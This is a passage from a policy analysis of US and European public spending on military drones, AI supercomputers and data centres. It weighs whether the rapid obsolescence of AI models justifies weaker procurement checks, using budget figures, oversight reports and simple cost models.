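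A late delivery isn't necessarily a loss. Operation Warp Speed also missed its first target by a wide margin, but its vaccines worked. Replicator's software trouble looks more like SBInet, where Boeing spent years trying to make separate sensors work as one system. The armoured-truck programme avoided that risk by accepting only proven technology. Replicator's planners set a deadline without an equally proven way to control a mixed group of drones.

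### The $54.6 billion request

The Trump administration folded Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that the Pentagon requested all $54.6 billion for the group as research and development money. For comparison, Senate appropriators later proposed $203 billion for research, development and testing across the whole department.

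Officials said little about what they would buy. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the military's budget, said that most of the money would go to rapid innovation and that the Pentagon did not intend to keep buying one design forever. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described the group as a pathfinder that was already testing companies' systems and giving them immediate feedback.

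Another Pentagon programme hopes to buy small attack drones for $2,300 each. At that price, $54.6 billion would pay for more than 23 million of them. Nobody is proposing that, so most of the money must be meant for larger machines, software or work that officials haven't described in public. Research budgets need room for discovery, but it is hard to see how anyone outside the Pentagon could judge whether the work requires $54.6 billion or a tenth of that.

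Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular defence budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs. Hurst said the Pentagon used reconciliation because it allowed more time to commit the money, some increases were meant to be one-time, and flexible funds suit technology that changes quickly.

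The extra time could reduce waste, given the evidence that officials buy worse projects when their budgets are about to expire. Hurst said a Pentagon loan office, which would also get most of its money from the special bill, might hold some back if it found few good opportunities. Treating the increase as a one-off is riskier, as the armoured trucks showed, because drones need batteries, spare parts, trained operators and new software for years after the military buys them.

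### What Congress has offered

Congress was sceptical from early on. In *‘A terrible risk’*, Novelly (2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators were making another special defence bill less likely. The same day, Insinna (2026) covered the House's version of the regular budget in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*. By August, three of the four committees that review the defence request had marked it up (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*).

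The Senate Appropriations Committee published its version in November. *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republican majority, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That includes an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, although the committee has spread the drone money across the military services. If the senators also keep the $1 billion that the Pentagon put in its regular budget, the group's work would receive about $4 billion, which is 7 percent of the request but almost 18 times the 2026 budget.

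| Money for the autonomous warfare group | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| 2027, regular budget | $1 billion | Requested |
| 2027, special bill | $53.6 billion | Requested, with little prospect of passing in full |
| 2027, Senate addition to the regular budget | $3 billion | Committee draft |

None of these sums is money spent, and Congress has not yet appropriated those for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a draft dated November 15, more than six weeks into the fiscal year, and the committee had not yet marked it up.

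The senators moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-off requests into the regular budget, including $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighter jets, each more than they added for the autonomous warfare group. The committee may have considered drones a lower priority. It may also have doubted that the group could use $54.6 billion well, since an office that received $225.9 million the year before would have had to grow enormously to manage it.

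The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects more generally to one-off money such as reconciliation funding, because manufacturers won't invest in new factories unless they expect orders to continue. It also notes that agencies had committed only half of the money in the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. This makes the Pentagon's need for another large sum look less urgent. But Hurst wanted the flexibility to wait, and some of the delay may have been sensible caution.

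The special bill's prospects have worsened since then. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, saying that a $350 billion package is "not going to happen". He thought a smaller bill might be possible, but mainly to cover the defence budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. Drones would then have to compete for funding with the costs of those operations.

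The midterm elections on November 3 also set a deadline. A party can use reconciliation to pass a bill without opposition votes only if it controls both the House and the Senate, and Breaking Defense warned when the request came out that Democrats might win one of them. Newly elected members take their seats in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again in the new Congress.

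### Contracts already under way

The Pentagon is moving ahead with drone purchases before it receives the $54.6 billion. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan to spend $1 billion over two years, in four rounds, on small drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target. In the round planned for February to July 2026, 12 companies were to make a total of 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, for $150 million. In the last round, the Pentagon expects to buy 150,000 drones from five companies at $2,300 each.

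This plan closely resembles the armoured-truck purchase. Several suppliers start with smaller orders, the weaker ones drop out, and the Pentagon can stop between rounds. The Pentagon has also said how many drones it wants and at what price, which it has not done in public for the $54.6 billion. The plan's success depends heavily on how officials choose the five companies that remain. If they give price too much weight, the military could end up with 150,000 drones that an enemy can easily jam.

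The Pentagon has also signed drone contracts with individual companies. In March 2026 the Army announced a contract with Anduril, a young company that makes drones and military software, worth up to $20 billion over five to ten years. Fortune (2026) reports that the contract combines 120 to 130 existing orders and is meant to make future ones much faster. Soon afterwards the Army signed an $87 million contract with Anduril, less than half a percent of the $20 billion ceiling. In May the military's counter-drone task force gave Perennial Autonomy a three-year contract worth up to $500 million to supply drones that intercept other drones (Scher, 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract*).

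The Anduril contract resembles KBR's wartime logistics contract, under which the Army placed orders for years without asking other companies for a price. Combining 120 orders cuts paperwork. Fortune describes the new deals with defence startups as fixed-price, so Anduril should have to absorb most cost overruns, whereas the government covered KBR's costs. A fixed price can still be too high, as the inspector general found with the trucks. The contract lets the Army move faster, but the Army would be better protected if it compared Anduril's products with a rival's before each large order.

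### A command that can buy its own weapons

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would combine the military's scattered drone efforts. Most such commands direct troops and equipment that the Army, Navy and other services provide. *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants this one to have its own budget and buying powers.

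Hegseth assigned the planning to a team called Project Agincourt, whose two leaders report directly to him. Owen West is a former Goldman Sachs trader who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser is a Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo they issued on November 30. Under the memo, the Pentagon is to consult Congress about its buying powers by the end of December, send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, and have the command begin operating by October 1, 2027.

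The new command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that the defence secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. That would probably give the command fewer powers than Hegseth wants, but perhaps enough to start buying. If so, Congress would be deciding how to supervise an organisation that was already spending money, as it did in Afghanistan.

The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027, but the command is not due to start work until the first day of fiscal year 2028. If Congress had agreed, officials could have committed billions of dollars before the headquarters meant to manage the drones existed. The smaller sum in the Senate draft reduces that risk, and the longer period for committing any reconciliation money would reduce it too.

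West and Strasiser want front-line troops to make more of the buying decisions. Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that they plan to measure success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a working solution that the military can expand, not by paperwork. There is a good argument for giving front-line users more say, since headquarters was slow to act on Marine commanders' request for armoured trucks, and Border Patrol agents had little say in SBInet's design.

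Speed alone is a poor measure, though, just as the amount spent was in Afghanistan. West and Strasiser themselves wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". A unit that wants to look fast can count a drone as fielded as soon as it arrives, whether or not the soldiers use it. The planners do ask for a solution that works, so they need someone outside the unit to judge whether it does.

### Advisers who sell drones

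In the same speech, Hegseth launched Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon under Hegseth plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which summarises Turse's reporting, names the study's leaders as Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Anduril founder Palmer Luckey. Hegseth's four-paragraph order emphasises AI, autonomy and robotics.

*Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reported that Musk's SpaceX and Luckey's Anduril could both benefit from the study's recommendations. Anduril already has a $20 billion Army contract. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported in February that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI had entered a secretive Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that respond to voice commands.

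None of this shows that either man has used his position improperly. Advising on the future of war is different from awarding a contract, and people who build drones know things that generals don't. But a study can favour a company without mentioning it, by recommending the kind of weapon it makes. Later checks may not remove that advantage, as Britain's VIP lane for protective equipment showed. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by publishing the advisers' financial interests and having people without such interests review the recommendations before they affect a budget.

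### Who checks the weapons?

The Pentagon has an office meant to help the military decide whether its AI is safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes the office's task as speeding up adoption by building trust through careful assessment, testing and monitoring. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for this responsible-AI work in 2023. Only three were filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

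The council that coordinates responsible AI across the military didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because officials prioritized other work. It still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 responsible-AI plan remained incomplete. The Air Force told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data and algorithms. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address a staff shortage.

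Ten people could never have checked every AI system in the military, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Much of the work falls to the services, and nine of the ten military organisations that GAO surveyed had taken steps to set up their own oversight bodies. The vacancies therefore don't end all checking, but they leave a service with a difficult problem few specialists to ask, when Hegseth has told the whole department in his January strategy to adopt AI faster.

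Independent testing of weapons is also stretched. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* covers a June 2026 GAO report on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. The services may be testing the rest themselves, and many of these programmes have nothing to do with drones. But the services also run the programmes, which creates the same risk as in SBInet, where the people responsible for the project could change its tests.

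The Pentagon also has fewer civilian staff to plan, make and inspect purchases. It cut about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total. GAO found that the department hadn't assessed the effects, according to *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, so it is unclear how many of the lost staff worked on contracts or testing.

The Pentagon failed its annual financial audit in November for the ninth time, Newsroom America reported. The failure means that auditors can't confirm that the accounts are accurate. It doesn't show that anyone stole or wasted money, and a clean audit wouldn't show that the drones work. Poor accounting matters more in a surge, because the department can't fully account for the equipment it already has and is about to acquire hundreds of thousands of small machines that it expects to lose. Hurst has changed the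 audit strategy, and the department hopes to pass in 2028, after the new command is due to start buying.

### The case for urgency

Hegseth argues that "the pace of war is changing faster than the processes to support it". Cheap computers and commercial manufacturing let almost any army build precise weapons, and a country that answers a cheap drone with an expensive missile will eventually run out of money or missiles. He wants large numbers of drones so that the enemy has to spend more to defend itself than the United States spends to attack. He still wants traditional weapons such as Tomahawk missiles.

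Some of the Senate appropriators who refused Hegseth the money accept much of this argument. In their explanatory statement, they wrote that military operations in 2026 had exposed shallow munitions stocks and that the Pentagon was buying innovative technology too slowly. The armoured trucks are the strongest precedent for Hegseth, because many of them probably arrived too late to save as many lives as they could have. Nobody audits the harm caused by such delays the way an inspector general can calculate the cost of a bad contract.

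Critics told Turse that the plans invite waste. One anonymous former official predicted a financial "fiasco". Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste, objected to deploying untested autonomous weapons in combat and said that the command's purpose was to cut out oversight. Hegseth has suggested testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible.

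Murphy is right that combat is a bad place to discover that a weapon doesn't work, particularly one that chooses its own targets. But some faults appear only in combat, where an enemy is trying to jam the signal and the operators are tired. So the Pentagon could test in stages, as the truck buyers did. It could require a drone model to pass basic tests of safety, accuracy and resistance to jamming, then send a few of the drones to a combat unit before ordering thousands.

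For this approach, the Pentagon needs testers more than time. Filling the seven vacant responsible-AI posts and publishing what the military has ordered and received would hardly delay drone deliveries. A full competition for every order would take longer, and the Pentagon might reasonably skip it in a war. Hegseth's argument justifies buying drones before they are perfect, but it doesn't explain why the offices that could tell him which ones work are short of staff.

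## Public money for AI supercomputers and data centres

The Pentagon can stop buying a bad drone after a few thousand units, but a government buying a supercomputer commits most of the money to one machine in one place, and nobody can use it until the hall, cooling and electricity are ready. Governments have bought such machines for decades. AI adds the risk that the chips will go out of date before the electrical work is finished.

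In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced four new supercomputers over two days. Lux and Discovery, with chips from AMD, were for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Equinox and Solstice, with chips from Nvidia, were for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, in a partnership that also includes the cloud company Oracle.

| Machine | AI chips | Promised | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
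| Lux | Over 4,000 | Early 2026 | Running by November 2026 |
| Discovery | Number not announced | Delivery in 2028, ready for use in 2029 | Not yet due |
| Equinox | 10,000 | 2026 | Still in planning in June 2026 |
| Solstice | 100,000 | No date | Still in planning in June 2026 |

### Who pays for Lux, and who uses it

The Department of Energy is buying Discovery through a traditional competition. It expects more than three years to pass between choosing the suppliers and scientists using the machine. Lux is the first example of a new model in which companies invest alongside the government. In *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), officials claimed the model would cut the wait from years to months.

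According to an official cited in Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux for the department, describes AMD as "co-investing", which implies that taxpayers are also paying part of the capital cost. Neither account makes clear who owns the hardware. The only price the department has given is more than $1 billion for Lux and Discovery together, which combines public and private money, so outsiders can't work out the public share of either machine.

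Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server running for an hour). Half go to the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump ordered in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The laboratory sells the other half. AMD will use some of that time to develop and test its products, and will offer some to partners of its choice. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, so ten such purchases would use up a year's paid time.

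This could be a good deal for the public. Scientists get half of a large machine for less than its full cost, and paying customers share the running costs. But AMD gets a building with power, experienced operators and a prominent showcase for its chips. Lockwood, who publishes notes on new supercomputers, understands that AMD will buy time on the machine at a price based on recovering the laboratory's costs. Whether that price is fair depends on which costs the laboratory includes and how much AMD paid towards the machine.

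### How the department chose its partners

The department said it had chosen Discovery's suppliers competitively, but didn't say that about Lux. It also announced the Argonne machines without giving a price, naming an owner or explaining how it had picked Nvidia and Oracle. Officials may have compared offers privately, but outsiders can't check whether another company would have offered better terms.

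Some details were apparently unsettled when the department made its announcements. Reuters listed Oracle among the developers of Lux, but Lockwood found that references to the company disappeared around early 2026. He also thought it unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would go. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* has since listed the laboratory's campus as Solstice's location.

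The laboratories are at least experienced buyers, and experience was an advantage in the Recovery Act programmes. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025), its computing centre has installed seven flagship machines since 2004, and each of the last four was once the world's fastest. Few of the agencies buying chatbots have comparable expertise.

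### Late, but still quick

Lux was supposed to be running by late April 2026. That summer, AMD expected the first funded projects to start on it in October. Lux entered the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by speed on conventional scientific calculations, in 14th place on November 16, and *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live. Scientists therefore got it about half a year late.

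A year is still very fast for a machine of this size, but the partnership can explain only part of that speed. Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling, whereas Discovery needs a new generation, so a conventional purchase of existing chips might also have been quicker than Discovery.

Equinox has done worse. NVIDIA (2025) said the companies expected it in the first half of 2026, and Department of Energy officials promised to start construction immediately (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, 2025). At the end of June 2026, Argonne's website still described Equinox and Solstice as in the planning stages. Solstice will be far harder to power, because its 100,000 chips, with their servers and cooling, would probably need 150 to 200 megawatts, as much as a small city.

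In July 2026, when Lux was not yet open, officials announced the first 278 Genesis Mission projects and more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The projects had other computers to use, including two existing ones at Argonne, so the delay in opening Lux needn't have left scientists idle.

### How quickly chips lose value

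Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. The large cloud companies mostly use five to six years. In early 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips last two to three years and that technology companies were overstating their profits. Nvidia replied that its customers' experience supported four to six years. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, and Nvidia benefits if buyers believe its chips last.

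How long an AI chip stays in use depends mainly on economics, since a three-year-old chip usually still works. Its owner retires it when a newer one does the same job so much more cheaply that the old one is no longer worth its electricity and floor space. Public laboratories can often wait longer to replace chips than companies competing to train the best model. Oak Ridge ran its Titan supercomputer, which opened in 2012, for about seven years, and the laboratory sells time on Lux in contracts of up to five years.

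Suppose a government spends $300 million on chips and $100 million on a building, and a missing power line then delays the opening by two years. If the building lasts 30 years, the delay wastes about $7 million of its value. If the chips last six years, the delay wastes $100 million of their value, or $200 million if Burry is right that they last three. The loss could be greater because chips tend to lose value fastest when they are new.

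Buyers can avoid most of this by ordering the chips last, once the power supply is certain, though they still lose time. Power problems do cause delays on this scale. The gas pipeline for a $165 billion Oracle data centre in New Mexico slipped to February 2027 after the state twice refused its route (Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to claim that events beyond its control have disrupted a contract (Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). The project is private, so companies and their lenders bear the delays, but a government that had agreed to rent the capacity could have been left waiting too.

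Careful buying can also leave a laboratory with old chips. Discovery will use AMD's MI430X, which LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer in Finland, is due to use in 2027. By the time American scientists start work on Discovery in 2029, the design will be about two years old. The department could offset this with a lower price or a right to substitute newer chips, but a long, cautious purchase with fixed hardware results in a slower machine than newer chips would provide.

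### Stopping and starting in Edinburgh

Britain lost time on a planned supercomputer but wasted few chips. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site for the £800 million machine, which was meant to be about 50 times as powerful as the country's best existing one. Labour won the election the next summer and shelved the project in August 2024, saying that the Conservatives had never set aside the money. By then the University of Edinburgh had spent £31 million on a building for the machine. In June 2025 the government reversed its decision and promised up to £750 million.

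The ten-month interruption did little direct damage because the government had stopped before buying the computer, and the university could keep the building for a later one. A later order could also get newer chips for the same money. But researchers lost at least ten months, and after almost two years of announcements there was still no supercomputer. Suppliers also had reason to charge more or bid less eagerly the next time. If ministers had cancelled after the chips arrived, they would have had to choose between running a machine they said they couldn't afford and leaving hundreds of millions of pounds' worth of hardware to age in storage.

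The Conservatives could have prevented the episode by funding the project before announcing it. Labour can fairly say it inherited an unfunded promise, though it found almost the same amount of money within a year.

### Europe's larger plans

EuroHPC, through which the EU and European governments jointly buy supercomputers, awarded the €387 million contract for LUMI-AI in September 2026 to a group led by Bull. According to Kelly (2026), *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, this is Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised it. France therefore owns a supplier to a body it helps govern. That is a reason to publish how the bids compared, but it isn't evidence of favouritism. The $450 million in the title of Lilly (2026), *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*, is the value of the whole contract, though AMD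 supplies only part of the machine.

The EU also wants to build "gigafactories", sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to finance four of them, and in April it raised the number to as many as five, with private companies providing much of the investment. By June it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. The formal competition, first planned for the end of 2025, slipped into 2026.

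The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, had already criticised similar plans. In May 2024 it found that the Commission's targets for AI investment were vague and out of date, and that EU money had attracted little extra private money. In April 2025 it reviewed the EU's plan to make 20 percent of the world's microchips by 2030. The Commission itself forecast 11.7 percent, and it controlled only about 5 percent of the €86 billion that the plan was supposed to mobilise.

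Both audits were about the Commission announcing totals that depended on money it could not make others spend, not about waste on useless equipment. The gigafactories have the same weakness. If private investors hold back, the EU might build fewer sites, which would cost taxpayers little, or governments might offer ever better terms to try to meet the target.

### Land, power and guarantees

Late supercomputers and unpublished deal terms are documented problems. Profiteering from these projects is so far only a possibility, but governments are offering companies several benefits that would be worth exploiting.

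Governments can also support AI data centres by leasing them public land. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private AI data centres and power plants. Companies were to lease the land, pay for construction and eventual dismantling, and arrange their own grid connections. These terms spare taxpayers most of the construction risk. But the government could still charge too little on a long lease, since a large secure site with power nearby is worth far more to a data centre developer than ordinary land. Competitive bidding would show how much developers are willing to pay.

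Power is harder to price because other customers share the grid. Critics of the Trump administration argued in November 2025 that households were already subsidising data centres through their electricity bills. A Biden administration order would have made data centre developers on federal land supply enough new clean power to match their needs, but Trump revoked it in July 2025. Whether households end up paying now depends largely on how state regulators divide the cost of new lines and power stations.

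The order that replaced Biden's tells the Commerce Department to offer large data centre projects financial help, which can include grants, loan guarantees and promises to buy their output. With a guarantee, the public would share the losses but not the profits, as it did with Solyndra. The chips in a data centre would also be poor collateral, because they lose value every month. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a government guarantee could make chips cheaper to finance. She withdrew the remark after criticism, and OpenAI's chief executive said the company didn't want guarantees for its data centres.

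A promise to buy capacity can be as valuable to a company as a guarantee. If the government agrees to rent all of a new data centre for ten years, the company can borrow cheaply because the government has to pay whether or not it needs the computers. The government also bears the risk that the chips will be outdated by year four. The government should therefore pay much less than a customer who can leave after a month. If officials accept the usual market price, they pay the company for a risk that the government is bearing. They could ask for the company's costs before signing, or require it to replace the chips on a fixed schedule.

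Suppliers may also gain influence through software. In April 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence and energy secretaries about Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD, which develops Slurm, the software government supercomputers use to decide which job runs when. She warned that Nvidia could make rivals' chips harder to use (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Lux, which is built on AMD's chips, can run Slurm but also supports an alternative. Slurm's code is open, so laboratories could maintain their own version if Nvidia neglected other companies' hardware, but they would need to keep enough engineers who can run it without Nvidia's help.

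## Does model obsolescence justify weaker controls?

AI chips go out of date over several years, and models go out of date faster because companies release new versions every few months. Some officials argue that the usual checks on public spending do more harm than good, because a model ages while buyers are still checking it. The armoured trucks and hospital gowns bought in earlier emergencies didn't have this problem, so if these officials are right, past emergency spending offers much less guidance on how to buy AI.

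### The case for speed

Suppose that in January 2025 an agency started buying an AI model to help its scientists. At the end of that month, OpenAI released a model that scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from the research group Epoch AI). If the agency had written the first model and its price into the contract and the purchase had taken two years, the agency would now be about to receive a model several generations old at hundreds of times the current price.

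Two years isn't an extreme assumption. GAO found that an agency could spend longer than that planning a purchase like HealthCare.gov before inviting bids. In 2025 it estimated that the Pentagon's largest weapon programmes would need almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version. Anil Chaudhry, who advises the Transportation Department on AI, said that market research from six months earlier "is no longer relevant by the time you write a contract", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*.

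Military officials add that rivals won't wait. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument the basis of the January 9 AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", presumably meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as intended. He told the department's AI office to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.

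Hegseth also listed testing, certification and contracting among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's guide for programme managers, sets the 30-day target beside binding requirements Congress wrote into the 2026 defence authorisation act.

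President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It calls for making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay", and gave the agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt new models from several companies. Small Wars Journal, which covers military affairs, points out that Trump dropped the previous memorandum's required layers of review before deployment.

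Trump kept other controls, however. The same memorandum calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods and a test range for national security AI. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, describes the policy as requiring both speed and safeguards. Whether agencies treat both as requirements will depend on which they fund and measure.

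*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump's executive order of June 2, gives the speed argument little support beyond its opening. Trump opens by crediting his administration with cutting bureaucracy and speeding up AI adoption, but the order's instructions mostly concern cyber defence and a voluntary arrangement for the government to see powerful models before release, and none of them changes how agencies buy AI. The proposed rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation could matter more, since it covers market research and emergency purchases.

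Some advocates of faster buying want more checks of a different kind. Devaki Raj, who ran an AI company that worked with the California Air National Guard on mapping wildfires, wrote in C4ISRNET that archaic rules were leaving governments behind. She also wanted contracts to include regular updates, and governments to hire people to evaluate the models periodically. Chaudhry recommends placing fixed-price, six-month orders under existing government-wide contracts. Both object to slow controls, which is much easier to justify than objecting to controls in general.

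### What falling prices do to a purchase

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, Epoch AI) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 66 percent a quarter, and slowed to 32 percent a quarter two years later.

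Prices that fall 13-fold a year give an agency a reason to buy in small amounts. If the price after t years is 13^−t times the starting price, the average price over the first year is (1 − 1/13) / ln 13, or about 36 percent of the starting price. An agency that prepays for a year at the first day's price therefore spends about 2.8 times as much as one that pays current prices throughout the year.

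An agency can get most of the saving without paying by the minute. The table shows what a year of steady use would cost under different payment terms, with the cost of prepaying set at 100.

| Payment terms | Prices fall 13-fold a year | Prices halve each year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year in advance | 100 | 100 |
| Every six months | 64 | 85 |
| Every three months | 49 | 79 |
| Every month | 40 | 74 |
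| As used | 36 | 72 |

The right-hand column is there because 13-fold may be far too high for a real buyer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected listed prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points, or roughly half, each year. Prices fell by only about 10 percent when measured with the methods that statistical agencies use for ordinary software, which follow the price of the same product over time.

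Epoch assumes a buyer who switches to whichever model is cheapest for a given score. An agency that keeps one model for a year would see something closer to Zhu's slowest rate. The benchmarks are another source of doubt. When Zhu excluded those that may have leaked into the models' training data, the estimate changed by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of its size. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

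Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and their token use grew faster than token prices fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running the most advanced models was becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as older levels of ability became cheaper. An agency that accepts a model good enough for its work can benefit from falling prices, but one that insists on the newest model, as Hegseth does, may not.

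The price evidence therefore weakens the case for signing long contracts quickly. An agency that rushes into a three-year prepaid deal for fear of being left behind locks itself into today's terms and falls behind as prices drop. Waiting does not help either, because a cheaper option will always be a few months away and staff have nothing to use in the meantime. The sensible response to falling prices is to buy a small amount now and make few commitments beyond that.

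### How long a delay is worth

To decide how much checking to do, an agency has to compare the money that controls save with the useful time they take up, rather than look at prices alone.

Suppose an agency has a fixed budget for a product that will be useful for T months from today. If it buys at once with weak controls, it loses a share W of the money, so the benefit is proportional to (1 − W) × T. If it spends D months on controls that cut the loss rate to S, more of the money works but for less time, and the benefit is proportional to (1 − S) × (T − D). The two are equal when:

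D = T × (W − S) / (1 − S)

Stronger controls are worth a delay only if they prevent more loss than the delay causes. If controls cut losses from 20 percent to 5 percent, a delay of up to 2.8 months is worthwhile for a product useful for 18 months, and up to 9.5 months for one useful for five years. These loss rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured a loss rate for AI purchases.

| Controls cut the loss rate from | Useful for 6 months | Useful for 18 months | Useful for 60 months |
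|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent to 15 percent | 0.4 months | 1.1 months | 3.5 months |
| 20 percent to 5 percent | 0.9 months | 2.8 months | 9.5 months |
| 50 percent to 10 percent | 2.7 months | 8 months | 26.7 months |

Hegseth and Chaudhry are right about purchases of a particular model that take two years. A product that is useful for 18 months would be worthless before it arrived, however much fraud the controls prevented. Even for a product that lasts five years, a two-year delay would make sense only if losses were at least 43 percent without the controls and 5 percent with them.

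By the same formula, two weeks of testing uses up less than 3 percent of a model's 18-month useful life, so it is worthwhile if it prevents the loss of about 3 percent of the money. Britain's buyers would have recovered many times that share by testing their gowns before the warranties expired. Even if a model is useful for only six months, controls that cut losses from 20 percent to 5 percent are worth a delay of about four weeks.

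The calculation also helps explain why people disagree about controls. A critic thinking of drones assumes a long useful life and an official thinking of chatbots assumes a short one, so they could agree on every fact about waste and still reach opposite conclusions.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Under the formula, the product's useful life ends on a fixed date, so each month of delay permanently removes a month of use. That is true if the contract names one model. If the contract instead entitles the agency to the newest model on the day of delivery, a delay still postpones the benefit, but the agency doesn't receive an outdated product. T then becomes the number of months for which the agency needs the work done, which could be decades for processing veterans' claims. An agency can therefore avoid much of the obsolescence problem by contracting for the newest model rather than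 a specific one.

The formula also assumes the benefits arrive evenly. If a model's usefulness halves every six months, the limit for the 18-month purchase falls from 2.8 months to about 1.3. If the checks cost 2 percent of the budget, the limit falls from 2.8 months to 2.5.

A real emergency changes the result much more. Suppose a hospital gets 60 percent of the benefit of a purchase in the first three months, as it might have with masks in spring 2020. Controls that cut losses from 20 percent to 5 percent would justify a delay of only about 24 days. If patients would die without masks that week, even a few days could be too long. The same reasoning applies to a drone that troops need for a battle next month.

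Officials who cite urgency should therefore be able to say what they would lose in the next few weeks. Hospitals could do that in 2020, and so could the Marines who asked for armoured trucks. An official who wants a chatbot before a rival agency gets one usually can't. The argument that AI is a race isn't enough to show that a purchase is urgent, because races can last for years, and in a long race a country also falls behind by paying for things that don't work.

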